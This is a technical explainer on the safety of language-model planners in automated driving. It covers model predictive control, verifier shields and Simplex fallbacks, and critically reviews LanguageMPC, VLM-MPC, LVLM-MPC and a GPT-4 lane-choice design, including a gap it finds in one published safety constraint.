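# Safety of language-model planners in automated driving: behavioural planning, verifier shields and model predictive control

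## How an automated car plans, and where a language model can enter

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using data from its sensors. Its software must locate the car, identify what surrounds it, decide what to do next, and turn that decision into steering and pedal commands many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers either wrote rules for making these decisions or trained software to make them from recorded driving. Since 2023, research groups and carmakers have also tried using language models. These are neural networks, trained on very large amounts of text, that produce text in response to a prompt. Given a description of a traffic scene, a language model can answer that the car should let a cyclist pass before changing lane. It can also give a wrong answer in confident wording, or the right answer two seconds late, so most serious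 designs check the answer separately before the car acts on it. The system's safety depends on what the model is used for, what the check can prove, and how much of the system has been tested in traffic.

### One lane change, from sensors to steering

An automated car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway and closing on a slow lorry. Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users. Its software is usually a chain of modules. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes the chain in Autoware, an open-source driving system widely used in research and on real vehicles. Perception comes first, then planning, then control, and the vehicle sends its position, heading and speed back to the start of the chain.

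Perception turns raw camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects and the automated car's position on the map. Here it finds the lorry 60 metres ahead and a faster car 40 metres behind in the left lane. Prediction estimates how these objects will move over the next few seconds. The lorry will probably hold its speed, and the car in the left lane will probably go past.

Behavioural planning then chooses the next manoeuvre. The ego vehicle could stay behind the lorry, pull out at once, or pull out after the faster car has passed. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) places lane changes, overtaking, merging and crossing junctions at this level, between choosing the route and computing the path. Another survey, *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), gives behavioural planning a decision horizon of about five seconds.

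Suppose the car decides to wait and then pull out. Trajectory planning, which much of the literature calls motion planning, computes the exact path and speed for the next few seconds. It turns a label such as "change lane" into a curve the car can physically follow, and *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that this layer has to account for vehicle dynamics. The result is a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller picks a waypoint a little way ahead, computes the steering angle and acceleration that should bring the car to it, and repeats. In Autoware, the default control step is 0.03 seconds, or about 33 steps a second.

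The planner looks much further ahead than the controller. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) computed trajectories eight seconds long on a Motional test car. The car drives only the beginning of each trajectory before a new one replaces it. If the planner issues ten trajectories a second, a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres between plans. A lane change takes several seconds, so at that rate the system plans the same lane change dozens of times, each time from new measurements, and can abandon it halfway if the car behind accelerates.

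Real systems divide the work in different ways. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares Autoware with Apollo, the platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Autoware runs a lane-driving and a parking scenario in parallel and selects one according to the distance to the destination. Its lane scenario has sub-modules for lane changes, junctions and traffic lights. Apollo selects a single scenario first and then works through its stages. Both systems produce a trajectory, and the controller does not depend on how the layers above produced it, which makes it easy to swap a language model into one of those layers.

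### Model predictive control: costs and constraints

Many systems compute the trajectory, or the steering commands that follow it, by model predictive control (MPC). The software solves an optimisation over a short future horizon, applies only the first control step, then measures again and solves again. In the form that Heim and colleagues use, with the notation slightly simplified, the problem is

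$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+\ell_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad C(x_k)\le 0,\quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\quad x_0=\text{the measured state.}$$

The state x holds the car's progress along a reference line, its sideways offset, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. The controls u are the changes in acceleration and steering angle. N is the number of steps in the horizon. The function ℓ is the cost of each step, a weighted sum of penalties for behaviour the designers want to avoid, such as harsh braking or straying from the reference, and ℓ_f is the added cost of the final state.

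The function f describes how the car moves. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. In Ishii's notation, a car at position (X, Y) with heading ψ, speed v, steering angle δ, acceleration a and wheelbase L obeys

$$X'=v\cos\psi,\quad Y'=v\sin\psi,\quad \psi'=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\quad v'=a.$$

A car under these equations cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot, so the optimiser never proposes a path that would require it.

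The distinction between the cost ℓ and the constraint C is important for safety. If the designers write "keep a large gap" into the cost, the optimiser weighs the gap against the other terms and will accept a smaller one for a big enough gain in progress or comfort. If they write "the gap must exceed ten metres" into C, the optimiser cannot accept nine metres, whatever the gain. Anyone allowed to change only the weights in ℓ can make the car drive more cautiously or more aggressively but cannot switch off a constraint.

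Hard constraints have two weaknesses in practice. First, they may conflict with the situation or each other, leaving the optimiser with no solution. This happens, for instance, if another car cuts in five metres ahead and no admissible control can restore a required ten-metre gap. Designers therefore often replace a hard constraint with a very heavy penalty in the cost function. Lab2Car uses both hard and soft road boundaries for this or a similar reason. Second, the optimiser can only constrain the gap to the other car's predicted position. Heim and colleagues concede that their constraints cannot eliminate collisions, because the predictions may be wrong.

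They replayed 1,602 half-minute driving scenarios from Las Vegas in a simulator, using a planner that had learned by imitating human drivers. When MPC only tracked the planner's output, the ego vehicle had 0.057 front collisions per scenario. Adding constraints for the road edge and other road users reduced this to 0.008, or roughly a dozen collisions in the whole set, but also reduced the average distance driven from 215 to 136 metres. When they kept these constraints but no longer had MPC track the planner's timing and speed, the average distance rose to 183 metres and the collision rate more than doubled to 0.019. The tuning of the cost function therefore still affected safety with the same constraints in place.

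### Why anyone tried a language model

The modular chain copes well with the traffic its builders foresaw. Jung and colleagues counted seven driving scenarios and fourteen traffic-rule components in Autoware, and twelve scenarios and nine components in Apollo. Roads also produce rare situations outside any such list, known as the long tail, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress sliding off a roof rack. *Drive Like a Human* (2023), an early argument for language models in the car, says that more training data does not solve this problem, because optimisation learns the dominant patterns and often overlooks infrequent ones, and there are always new cases to collect. People manage because they know a great deal about the world that they did not learn from driving.

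Language models pick up something like that knowledge from text. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) speaks of "a form of 'common sense'" and expects reasoning to carry the models through corner cases. A second attraction is explanation. *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2024) counts the opacity of existing systems among the obstacles to public trust, and a language model can at least write down reasons, in what researchers call its chain of thought. (Whether those reasons match what the car then does is an empirical question, and a later section takes it up.)

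Language models have some faults that are a problem in a driving system. They hallucinate, producing plausible statements with no basis in the input, such as reporting a gap in traffic that does not exist. The same prompt can give different answers, which makes tests hard to repeat. A model trained on text also has no built-in equations of motion. Heim and colleagues note that even planners trained on driving data do not by themselves guarantee a path that a car can physically follow.

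Delay is also a problem, because a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres while a model takes two seconds to answer. How much this matters depends on the layer. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a driving network that runs within a limit of 50 milliseconds per cycle. When it updated its control command only five times a second and held the command constant in between, its closed-loop driving collapsed. A manoeuvre chosen for the next five seconds can stay useful somewhat longer than a control command, though in the lane-change example two seconds may be enough for the faster car to arrive alongside.

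*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey from control engineering, describes these faults in terms familiar to that field. Delay in the model resembles delay on a communication line, and a failed call resembles a lost packet, after which the last setting stays in force. The survey writes the setting the model returns as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error, including hallucinations. If the probability of an error larger than any given ε is at most a known β(ε), and if the fast controller underneath stays stable when its input is disturbed, then the combined system should stay within a bound that grows with the error and with the time between calls. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem. The survey finds that the literature lacks a bounded description of the model's error, which β is meant to supply, and without one the template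 yields no number for any particular car.

### Four places for the model

Language models have entered the driving chain at four places:

- Setting the controller's weights. The model looks at the scene and returns numbers for the cost function, say more weight on the gap and less on speed. MPC still computes every command.
- Choosing a manoeuvre. The model answers "change left" or "yield", and a conventional planner works out the trajectory.
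- Writing the trajectory. The model itself outputs waypoints. This usually takes a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which extends a VLM to output driving actions or trajectories.
- Monitoring another planner. A conventional planner drives, and the language model watches for scenes or plans that look wrong, or steps in only when the normal plan has failed.

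Du and Chan classify the roles of language models in control systems in a similar way, from models that only interpret information for a controller to models that output the control actions. They conclude that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast loop. They put LanguageMPC, an early system that sets controller weights, in their middle category, where the model adjusts parameters and a certified controller keeps the loop stable. Their rule is a sound first guide, but stability does not guarantee a car's safety, because a stable controller will closely follow even a trajectory that leads into the path of an oncoming lorry.

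Monitoring fits the rule least well. A monitor that doesn't control the steering cannot steer the car into anything, but a missed alarm removes a protection that the rest of the design may rely on, and a false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily in fast traffic.

### Verifiers, shields and something to fall back on

A verifier tests a proposed action or trajectory against stated safety conditions before the car carries it out. A shield is a verifier that can block or replace an unsafe action. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) also require a shield to interfere as little as possible. They describe a game between the controller and its environment, in which the environment may make any move the model of the world permits. The ideal shield forbids an action exactly when the controller could no longer guarantee safety after taking it.

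Most of the difficulty lies in ensuring safety "from then on". Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at speed. A verifier that checks only positions would pass both cases. A useful one must also consider speed, braking ability and what other road users could do in the meantime. One way is to compute every state the vehicle could reach, as the SanDRA design does for each proposed action. The verifier's information may also arrive late, so Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built shields that tolerate delayed observations and tested them on simulated vehicles.

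A car travelling at 100 km/h still has to act when no proposed action passes the verifier's check. It therefore needs a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking in lane, prepared before it carries out any proposal. If the car changes lane and the verifier only then detects that braking there would cause a rear-end collision, it is too late to prepare a fallback.

The standard way to assemble these parts is the Simplex architecture: an unverified high-performance controller, a verified baseline controller, and a switch that hands over to the baseline when the safety conditions come under threat. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, write the switching rule as

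$$u_t=\begin{cases}u_t^{\text{nom}} & \text{if } u_t^{\text{nom}} \text{ is admissible}\\ u_t^{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here u^nom is the command the planner proposes and u^safe is the fallback. In their version, the monitor simulates the command for a fixed number of steps and rejects it if any predicted state breaks a limit on distance, time to collision or road margin. This approach is attractive for language models because nobody needs to prove anything about the planner, as long as the fallback and the switch are correct.

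However, Simplex protects only what its conditions cover. In 108 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked collision risk detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same rate as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73%. A language model that misreads a road-closure sign would make the same kind of error, and a collision check would miss it.

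Control barrier functions offer a gentler kind of shield, one that adjusts a command where Simplex would discard it. The designer picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the car is safe. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the car stays in the safe set if the controller always chooses a command u with

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

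where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large and more slowly as it gets small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A safety filter then looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies this inequality.

Behind the lorry, let h be the gap minus 1.5 seconds' worth of the ego vehicle's speed, and let α(h) be h/2 per second. At 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at a steady 20 m/s, h is 2.5 metres, and the condition requires an acceleration of at most −2.5 m/s². If the planner's command exceeds that limit, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the planner already brakes harder, the filter leaves the command unchanged. The guarantee holds only if the motion model is accurate and the brakes can always deliver the required deceleration. The simplest filter in Ames and colleagues' account assumes unlimited control inputs,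 which is unrealistic for a car on a wet road.

### What a test can show

These guarantees all rest on assumptions, so the designs also need tests, which can be open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop testing compares a planner's output with recorded driving. The planner receives a recorded moment, proposes a trajectory, and then receives the next recorded moment regardless of what it proposed. This is easy to run and repeat, but small errors never accumulate, because the recording keeps returning the car to where the human driver had it. In closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a road, the plans change what happens next, so a planner that drifts ten centimetres to the left must continue from there.

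Heim and colleagues used both kinds. On a private track, their imitation-trained planner, with constraints only for the road edge, twice failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and the safety driver took over. An open-loop replay of the recorded moment confirmed that the planned trajectory would have ended in a collision and that constraints for other road users would have prevented it. When the team repeated the scenarios on the track with those constraints on, the car stopped safely. It also tended to stay stopped, because the planner kept proposing to stand still, and the team decided not to use that combination on public roads.

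A different planner did drive on the Las Vegas Strip, in casino pick-up and drop-off areas. It was in control for just under two hours, covered 641 metres and needed no safety-related takeover. As in all the team's drives, an experienced safety driver sat ready. In this kind of supervised operation, the driver's takeover is the last line of defence. In driverless operation nobody in the car stands by to take over, so the system must handle or safely end every situation in its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. Good supervised results therefore do not carry over directly, because a fail-safe manoeuvre has to replace the safety driver's takeover.

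Clean records also need some arithmetic. Suppose a car completes n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. The planner that went to the Strip had earlier completed 18 staged scenarios on the private track without a safety-related takeover. By the exact formula, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

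Even that figure holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the driving in question. Eighteen staged overtakes and narrow gaps on one track are hardly independent samples of city traffic, so the bound for city traffic could be much worse. A developer would need about three million trips without a failure, all with the same software, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in a million ends in a failure.

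## LanguageMPC: a language model that sets the controller's weights

A cost function with fixed weights suits some traffic situations better than others. Holding speed, for example, matters much more on an open road than in a left turn across oncoming cars. In *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), a language model therefore chooses the weights for each scene, while MPC still computes every command.

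### From a traffic scene to controller settings

The language model receives text and no images. In the one decision that Sha and colleagues print in full, the ego vehicle is turning left at 8 m/s at a junction with no traffic light, and a car is approaching from the opposite lane at 4 m/s, 19.7 metres away. The text includes these figures, the other car's position and speed at each of the last ten 0.1-second steps, the roads at the junction and the waypoints of the intended path.

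The model then works through a fixed sequence of queries, each of which returns only the information and reasoning instructions for that step. For each other vehicle in turn, it states the intended movement and records a 1 if the vehicle affects the ego vehicle and a 0 if not. Next it picks a situation from a short list, which for a junction is crossing normally, waiting or crossing fast. Finally it picks one of fifteen actions, each a range of steering angles combined with speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. In the paper's printed example, the model marks the oncoming car with a 1, chooses to wait, and picks steering slightly left while slowing down.

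The controller minimises the sum, over its horizon, of a cost of the form

$$C(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each residual r measures how far the car's state s or action a is from a target ψ, the function n turns that distance into a penalty, and w is the weight. The model's answers enter as follows:

- The observation matrix has one row per surrounding vehicle. The software multiplies each row by the 1 or 0 that the model recorded, so a vehicle marked 0 drops out of the controller's calculations.
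- The weight matrix comes from the chosen situation. The designers prepared one matrix for each situation, and the one for waiting puts slowing down ahead of following the path.
- The action bias comes from the chosen action. Fixed rules turn it into a target acceleration and steering angle, and the controller pays a cost for departing from them. The other terms can still outweigh it.

Because the language model only selects from prepared weight matrices, a hallucination can make it choose the wrong matrix but not generate absurd weights. The observation matrix is riskier, because if the model wrongly marks a motorcycle with a 0, the controller plans as if the motorcycle were not there.

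The printed example also weakens some of the claims for the method. The prompt includes the rule that left-turning vehicles must yield to oncoming traffic, so the decision to wait is weak evidence of common sense. In the model's reasoning, the action is first "slightly right", is then described as steering slightly left, and is finally recorded as "slightly left". The recorded action was the sensible one, but the reasoning does not support it. The exchange took eight replies with only one other car in the scene. The two cars were approaching each other at 11.9 m/s, fast enough to close 19.7 metres in 1.7 seconds.

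### The simulator results

Sha and colleagues selected 25 difficult cases in each of five scenarios in a traffic simulator. They compared LanguageMPC with a planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) and with an MPC with fixed settings that engineers had tuned and validated on a real vehicle. Each cell below lists results in the order reinforcement learning / MPC / LanguageMPC.

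| Scenario | Collisions | Target not reached in 200 s | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with lights | 6 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 0 | 14.1 / 17.7 / 25.7 |
| Junction without lights | 9 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 29.4 / 30.7 / 42.2 |
| Driving in lane | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 6.8 / 6.8 / 6.7 |
| Roundabout | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 30.3 / 30.4 / 31.9 |
| Emergency avoidance | 11 / 8 / 3 | 0 / 4 / 2 | 16.9 / 17.3 / 16.7 |

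Over the 125 cases, collisions fell from 13 with plain MPC to 3 with the language model, a large improvement over a reasonable baseline. The car also took eight to twelve seconds longer at junctions, so some of the improvement probably came from waiting more. An MPC with weights tuned for yielding might have achieved part of it, but LanguageMPC did not include that comparison.

The paper's main measure, "overall cost", adds up travel time, the delay to other traffic, and penalties for making others brake or coming too close. It contains no term for collisions. In roundabouts, plain MPC scored slightly better than LanguageMPC (50.6 against 50.8, where lower is better), although it crashed once and failed to finish three times.

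The samples are small for any claim about safety. Three collisions in 25 emergencies is a rate of 12%, and a clean record in 25 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, by the formula for clean records. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of other vehicles, so the tests did not cover perception errors. The team also did not test the controller with deliberately wrong answers. The paper gives only one worked example each for coordination between two cars on a narrow road, driving style on request and roadworks. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), whose design the next section covers, object in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* that LanguageMPC includes no safety analysis and ignores uncertainty in the predictions.

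### Why weights alone guarantee nothing

Suppose a passenger wants to travel at 30 m/s where the safe speed is 20 m/s, and the controller picks the speed v that minimises

$$w_1(v-30)^2+w_2(v-20)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v^*=\frac{30w_1+20w_2}{w_1+w_2}.$$

With equal weights, the car drives at 25 m/s. With w₁:w₂ at 1:9 it drives at 21 m/s, and at 1:99 it drives at 20.1 m/s. If w₁ is above zero, no finite w₂ brings the speed down to 20 m/s. If the language model reverses the 1:9 weights and returns 9:1, the car drives at 29 m/s. Adding the constraint v ≤ 20 gives 20 m/s in all these cases.

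The result depends partly on the squared penalty, which is almost flat near 20 m/s, so slight speeding adds almost no penalty. A penalty of w₂ times the excess speed would hold the car at exactly 20 m/s once w₂ reached 20 times w₁. But a model that can raise w₁ could bring w₂ back below that threshold, and the car would speed again.

LanguageMPC is open to this objection. In Sha and colleagues' formulation, the controller minimises a weighted sum subject to the vehicle's dynamics, and no inequality constraint forbids a small gap.

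A designer can guard against bad weights by keeping the safety limits in the controller as hard constraints, which the weights cannot change. Bad weights then make the ride slow or jerky but not unsafe, provided that the constraints are right and the car can meet them. If the constraint is v ≤ 20 m/s, it is too high for a wet bend where the safe speed is 15 m/s, and a car already travelling at 25 m/s needs one second of braking at 5 m/s² to meet it.

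For LanguageMPC, the reply would also require changing the observation matrix, since a minimum gap protects only the vehicles that the controller takes into account. The constraint would have to cover every detected vehicle, regardless of which ones the model recorded. An ablation by Sha and colleagues, which tested the system with parts removed, suggests that this would have little downside. At junctions without lights, the weights and action bias alone eliminated both of plain MPC's collisions, while vehicle selection alone eliminated neither. The pattern was the same at roundabouts, where plain MPC had one collision. Adding vehicle selection to the weights and bias mainly reduced the delay to other traffic.

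### VLM-MPC: new settings every five seconds

*VLM-MPC* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the menu of situations with numerical parameters. Every five seconds, a vision-language model receives the front camera image, a short description of weather, light and road from a separate image classifier, and the states of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead. The model returns six parameters: the horizon length, the desired speed, the desired headway in seconds, and weights on speed, headway and control effort. The speed weight stays at 1, so the other two are relative to it. The first request in each scene also includes average settings from comparable recorded drives. MPC runs about every 0.1 seconds and keeps the last settings until new ones arrive. It controls only speed, not steering.

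The headway is again a cost. With the slack term left out, the controller minimises

$$\sum_k\ Q\,(v_k-v^d)^2+R\,u_k^2+Q^h\,(\Delta x_k)^2,$$

where v^d is the desired speed, u the commanded acceleration and Δx the difference between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead or to a stop line. Speed and acceleration have limits, but slack variables soften even those, so the solver may exceed them at a price. The wish for speed and the wish for a gap pull against each other just as in the two-weight example.

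In one of the paper's cases, a car was approaching a junction in Boston in the rain. The model first set a desired speed of 6.5 m/s, then cut it to 2.0 m/s five seconds later. According to Long and colleagues, the car would not have stopped safely and smoothly before the line if the desired speed had stayed at 6.5 m/s. At that speed the car would cover more than 30 metres between two updates, so a late or wrong update could have taken it over the line.

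The team tested the system on 303 scenes from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They measured safety by post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, with one second as the threshold. They sorted the scenes into eight groups by rain, darkness and the presence of a junction, and reported the smallest interval in each. VLM-MPC never fell below 1.03 seconds, and plain MPC with fixed average settings never fell below 1.10 seconds. VLM-MPC had a larger minimum than plain MPC in six of the eight groups, and both exceptions were at junctions. The recorded drivers had a larger minimum than VLM-MPC in six groups. Each minimum comes from a single encounter, so small differences mean little.

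A language model that output the driving actions directly did much worse. Its margin fell to 0.45 seconds in one group and 0.75 in another, and one of its trajectories required braking at 23.2 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. All the versions with MPC kept acceleration between −3.5 and 3 m/s². Most of the safety in these results therefore seems to come from the controller, and the language model's contribution is harder to detect.

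Llava 1.6, the small model in the main tests, took an average of 3.42 seconds to answer on a desktop graphics card, which is within the five-second cycle. GPT-4o took about ten seconds. Llava's output was usable in 99.7% of scenes, but in only 87.5% when the team left out the description of weather and road, because the model then omitted parameters or formatted them incorrectly. The experiments assumed perfect perception.

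### LVLM-MPC: checking the manoeuvre before adopting it

In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025) used the language model to select a manoeuvre, not to set the controller's weights. GPT-4o receives a bird's-eye image and a text description of a motorway and outputs one of three commands: change left, stay, or change right. Software called MPC Builder then assembles an optimisation problem from prepared parts, such as the vehicle's motion, lane keeping, lane changing and following the car ahead. A fixed rule adds a minimum-distance constraint for each of up to six nearby vehicles. Because the language model does not select these vehicles, the design avoids the weakness of LanguageMPC's observation matrix.

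The architecture's main addition is a procedure for checking a new command before it takes effect. MPC Builder takes the control sequence from the previous step, simulates it under the new problem and checks every constraint. If all of them hold, the car starts the manoeuvre. If not, the controller solves an intermediate problem, which keeps the constraints of the current task and adds a penalty for violating those of the new one. For example, when the gap is too short for a lane change, the car stays in its lane and adjusts its speed until the gap is long enough. After 50 unsuccessful steps, MPC Builder rejects the command, returns to the previous task and reports the rejection to the language model.

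Atsuta and colleagues ran 30 simulated episodes of 50 seconds each in dense three-lane traffic, with a prompt in which the passengers were in a hurry. Their system had no collisions. When a simple controller without trajectory planning carried out the model's commands, only 4 of 30 episodes were collision-free. This difference mostly shows the value of using MPC at all. A fairer baseline is the same MPC without the check and the intermediate problem, which kept the required distance in 94.8% of lane changes, compared with 100% for the full system. Of the 133 lane changes that GPT-4o ordered, MPC Builder assisted seven and rejected two. Without the intermediate problem, it rejected 17, and the cars covered less distance.

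The most informative test removed the safe distance from the prompt. GPT-4o then ordered 158 lane changes, 52 of which needed assistance from MPC Builder. The full system still had no collisions and kept the required distance every time. For MPC without the check, removing the distance from the prompt lowered the share of safe lane changes by 20.8 percentage points. In these runs, the full system's safety did not depend on the language model following its instructions.

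The guarantee is weaker than the architecture suggests. Atsuta and colleagues conclude from their tests that the motion planner must enforce hard constraints, but their solver cannot enforce them. It draws random control sequences and favours those with lower costs, so the team replaced each constraint with a fixed penalty of 100 for breaking it. In the two-weight example, a penalty of 100 for exceeding 20 m/s would compete with a cost of 100w₁ for obeying the limit. The two are equal at w₁ = 1, and at w₁ = 2 the controller would break the limit. The language model cannot change the weights here, but the designers must ensure that the penalty outweighs the other costs in every task, and they acknowledge having no systematic method for setting it.

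The horizon is also only one second (20 steps of 0.05 seconds), so a lane change can satisfy every constraint over that second and still lead into a closing gap. The controller predicts that other vehicles will hold their speed. A car that cuts in can also break the constraints of the previous task, although the paper describes a return to that task as guaranteed to be feasible because those constraints never lapsed.

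Thirty episodes without a failure, 25 minutes of simulated driving in total, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per episode. The tests also leave out the effect of GPT-4o's response delay, because Atsuta and colleagues paused the simulation each time until the model had answered. They name this delay as a primary limitation and plan real-time, real-world experiments.

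## The Northwestern design: the controller's feasibility as the safety check

In LVLM-MPC, the controller can reject the language model's lane change. Wang and colleagues, at Northwestern University with partners at Yale and Liverpool, published a simpler form of this arrangement in November 2023 and presented it in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their design, GPT-4 chooses a lane, and the software writes that lane into the MPC problem as a constraint. If the optimiser finds a trajectory, the car drives it. If not, the software sends GPT-4 a text message that the lane is infeasible, and GPT-4 chooses again. The controller is therefore also the verifier, and the check is only as good as the constraints in the optimisation problem.

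### From a lane to an optimisation problem

The tests used a one-way, three-lane road in HighwayEnv, an open-source motorway simulator. GPT-4 receives a text that describes where each nearby car is, whether it is faster or slower than the ego vehicle, and what it will probably do next. The text also gives an estimated time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speed. GPT-4 must choose the left, middle or right lane and give its reasons.

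Wang and colleagues first set out the MPC problem without a language model. The controller chooses accelerations and steering angles u for the next k steps to minimise

$$-x_{t+k}+\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1}\lVert u_{i+1}-u_i\rVert,$$

where x is the position along the road. The first term rewards progress and the second penalises abrupt changes of control. The car must obey the bicycle model, stay on the road and keep a distance L from every other car in its own lane.

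The condition "in its own lane" makes this problem hard, because whether a car in the left lane matters at step i depends on the ego vehicle's lane at that step, which the optimiser has yet to determine. A lane is a whole number (0, 1 or 2), so the optimiser cannot improve it through small adjustments, as it can with an acceleration, and has to treat different sequences of lanes as separate cases. Ten steps and three lanes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, although a car could physically drive only a few of them. Problems of this type are called mixed-integer nonlinear programs, and Wang and colleagues often found this one infeasible in practice.

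GPT-4's answer fixes the lane, which removes the integer variable. The relevant cars are then known in advance, and the optimiser only has to choose accelerations and steering angles. One either-or choice remains, because a car can keep its distance from another by staying behind it or by getting ahead of it. An optimiser that works by small adjustments may search only one of these options and report "infeasible" when a trajectory exists for the other. This error slows the car's progress but is not dangerous in itself.

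A more serious problem is that the printed formulation requires the ego vehicle to be in the chosen lane but does not specify the step from which this applies. If it applied from the start, every lane change would be infeasible, so in practice it must apply later. Until then the ego vehicle is still in its old lane, but the printed safety constraint covers only cars in the new one. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 34 m/s, 20 metres behind a car at 25 m/s, and needs three seconds to leave the lane. It would close 27 metres, more than the gap, and the printed constraints would not rule out the collision.

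### The verdict as text

In an exchange published by Wang and colleagues, the ego vehicle is in the middle lane. The prompt lists slower cars ahead in the middle and left lanes and a faster car ahead in the right lane. GPT-4 picks the right lane because it has the longest time to collision, 50.11 seconds. The optimiser finds no trajectory, and the software sends back a message that this lane is "unfortunately infeasible". GPT-4 then proposes the left lane and calls it clear and safe, although the prompt had listed a slower car there. This time the optimiser finds a trajectory, and GPT-4 receives the message that "the verifier is happy with this decision".

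Wang and colleagues call this in-context safety learning. The model's weights do not change. The verdict is added to the conversation as text and can influence later answers only while it remains there. In the example, GPT-4's reply includes a commitment to follow the feedback in the near future because the scene will stay similar for a short time. That is sensible for a few seconds, but a lane blocked by a lorry alongside becomes feasible once the lorry has gone. The old verdict may then keep the model from choosing that lane.

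The verdict also doesn't include which constraint failed, by how much, or when a gap might open, so the model can only try another lane. Atsuta and colleagues criticise Wang's design because a feasibility flag alone can leave the car stuck while the model keeps proposing a manoeuvre that stays infeasible. They add that the language model runs less often than the controller, so a plan it selected as optimal may be infeasible from the car's actual position when the controller tries to start it. They designed their intermediate problem to fix this.

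Later work has kept the feasibility check. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) calls for checks that remove unrealistic plans before execution, and *Reason--Imagine--Act* (2026) argues for giving the model physical feedback while it is still deciding.

### A gap in the printed safety constraint

For each other car, the prediction module gives a range of possible positions at each future step. Wang and colleagues assume that the true position always lies within this range, which is a simple form of set-based prediction. If the lower and upper ends of the range are $\underline{x}_i$ and $\overline{x}_i$, the printed safety constraint is

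$$|x_i-\underline{x}_i|\ge L\quad\text{and}\quad |x_i-\overline{x}_i|\ge L.$$

This constraint keeps the ego vehicle away from both ends of the range of positions the other car could reach, but allows it in between. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 34 m/s, a car 40 metres ahead in the same lane travels at 25 m/s, and L is 5 metres. The car ahead may brake at up to 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the default comfort limits for surrounding traffic in the HighwayEnv simulator, according to its maintainer, the Farama Foundation. After three seconds, the car ahead will be between 92.5 and 128.5 metres from the ego vehicle's starting point. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it will be at 102 metres. This satisfies the constraint because it is more than 5 metres from either end, even though the other car could be there too.

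Whether the ego vehicle could reach the middle of the range without failing an earlier check depends on the length of the time steps, because the controller checks positions only at those steps. On the way, the vehicle must cross a ten-metre strip around the lower end of the range, which takes 0.46 seconds in this example. With one-second steps, it is 12 metres short of the lower end after two seconds and 9.5 metres past it after three, so the plan passes every check. If the car ahead had braked fully, the two would have collided between the checks. With steps shorter than 0.46 seconds, at least one check falls inside the strip and the optimiser must reject the plan.

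Wang and colleagues do not state their step length. The Farama Foundation lists HighwayEnv's defaults as one decision per second and 15 simulation steps per second. The plan would pass the safety check if the step length matched one of these defaults and fail if it matched the other.

The ego vehicle could also enter the range from the side. When the optimiser chooses the lane, the constraint applies to another car only while both are in the same lane. The ego vehicle could therefore start level with a car in the next lane and move across once the predicted range had grown wide enough to have a permitted middle. Fixing the lane prevents this if the constraint covers cars in the target lane from the first step, because the range is still narrow then and a car alongside makes the lane change infeasible.

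The correct condition is that the ego vehicle must be either behind the whole range or ahead of it:

$$x_i\le\underline{x}_i-L\quad\text{or}\quad x_i\ge\overline{x}_i+L.$$

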